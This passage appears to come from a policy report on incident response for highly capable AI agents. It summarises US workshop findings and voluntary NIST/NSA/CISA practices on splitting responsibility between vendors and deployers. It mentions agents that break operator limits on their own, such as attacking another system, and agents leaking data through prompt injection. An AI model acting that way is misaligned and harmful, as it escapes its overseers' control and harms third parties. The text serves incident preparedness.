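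The United States has not settled how to divide responsibility either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. This gap is most serious during an incident, when the deployer may have to ask a vendor for logs or a shutdown that the contract never mentioned.

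*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It uses one definition for both single agents and systems of sub-agents. The practices concern incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. They would cover an agent that attacks another system on its own initiative, but not one that leaks data because of a prompt injection. A deployer therefore needs a plan for both kinds of incident, with a named contact at each vendor whose logs or credentials it would need.
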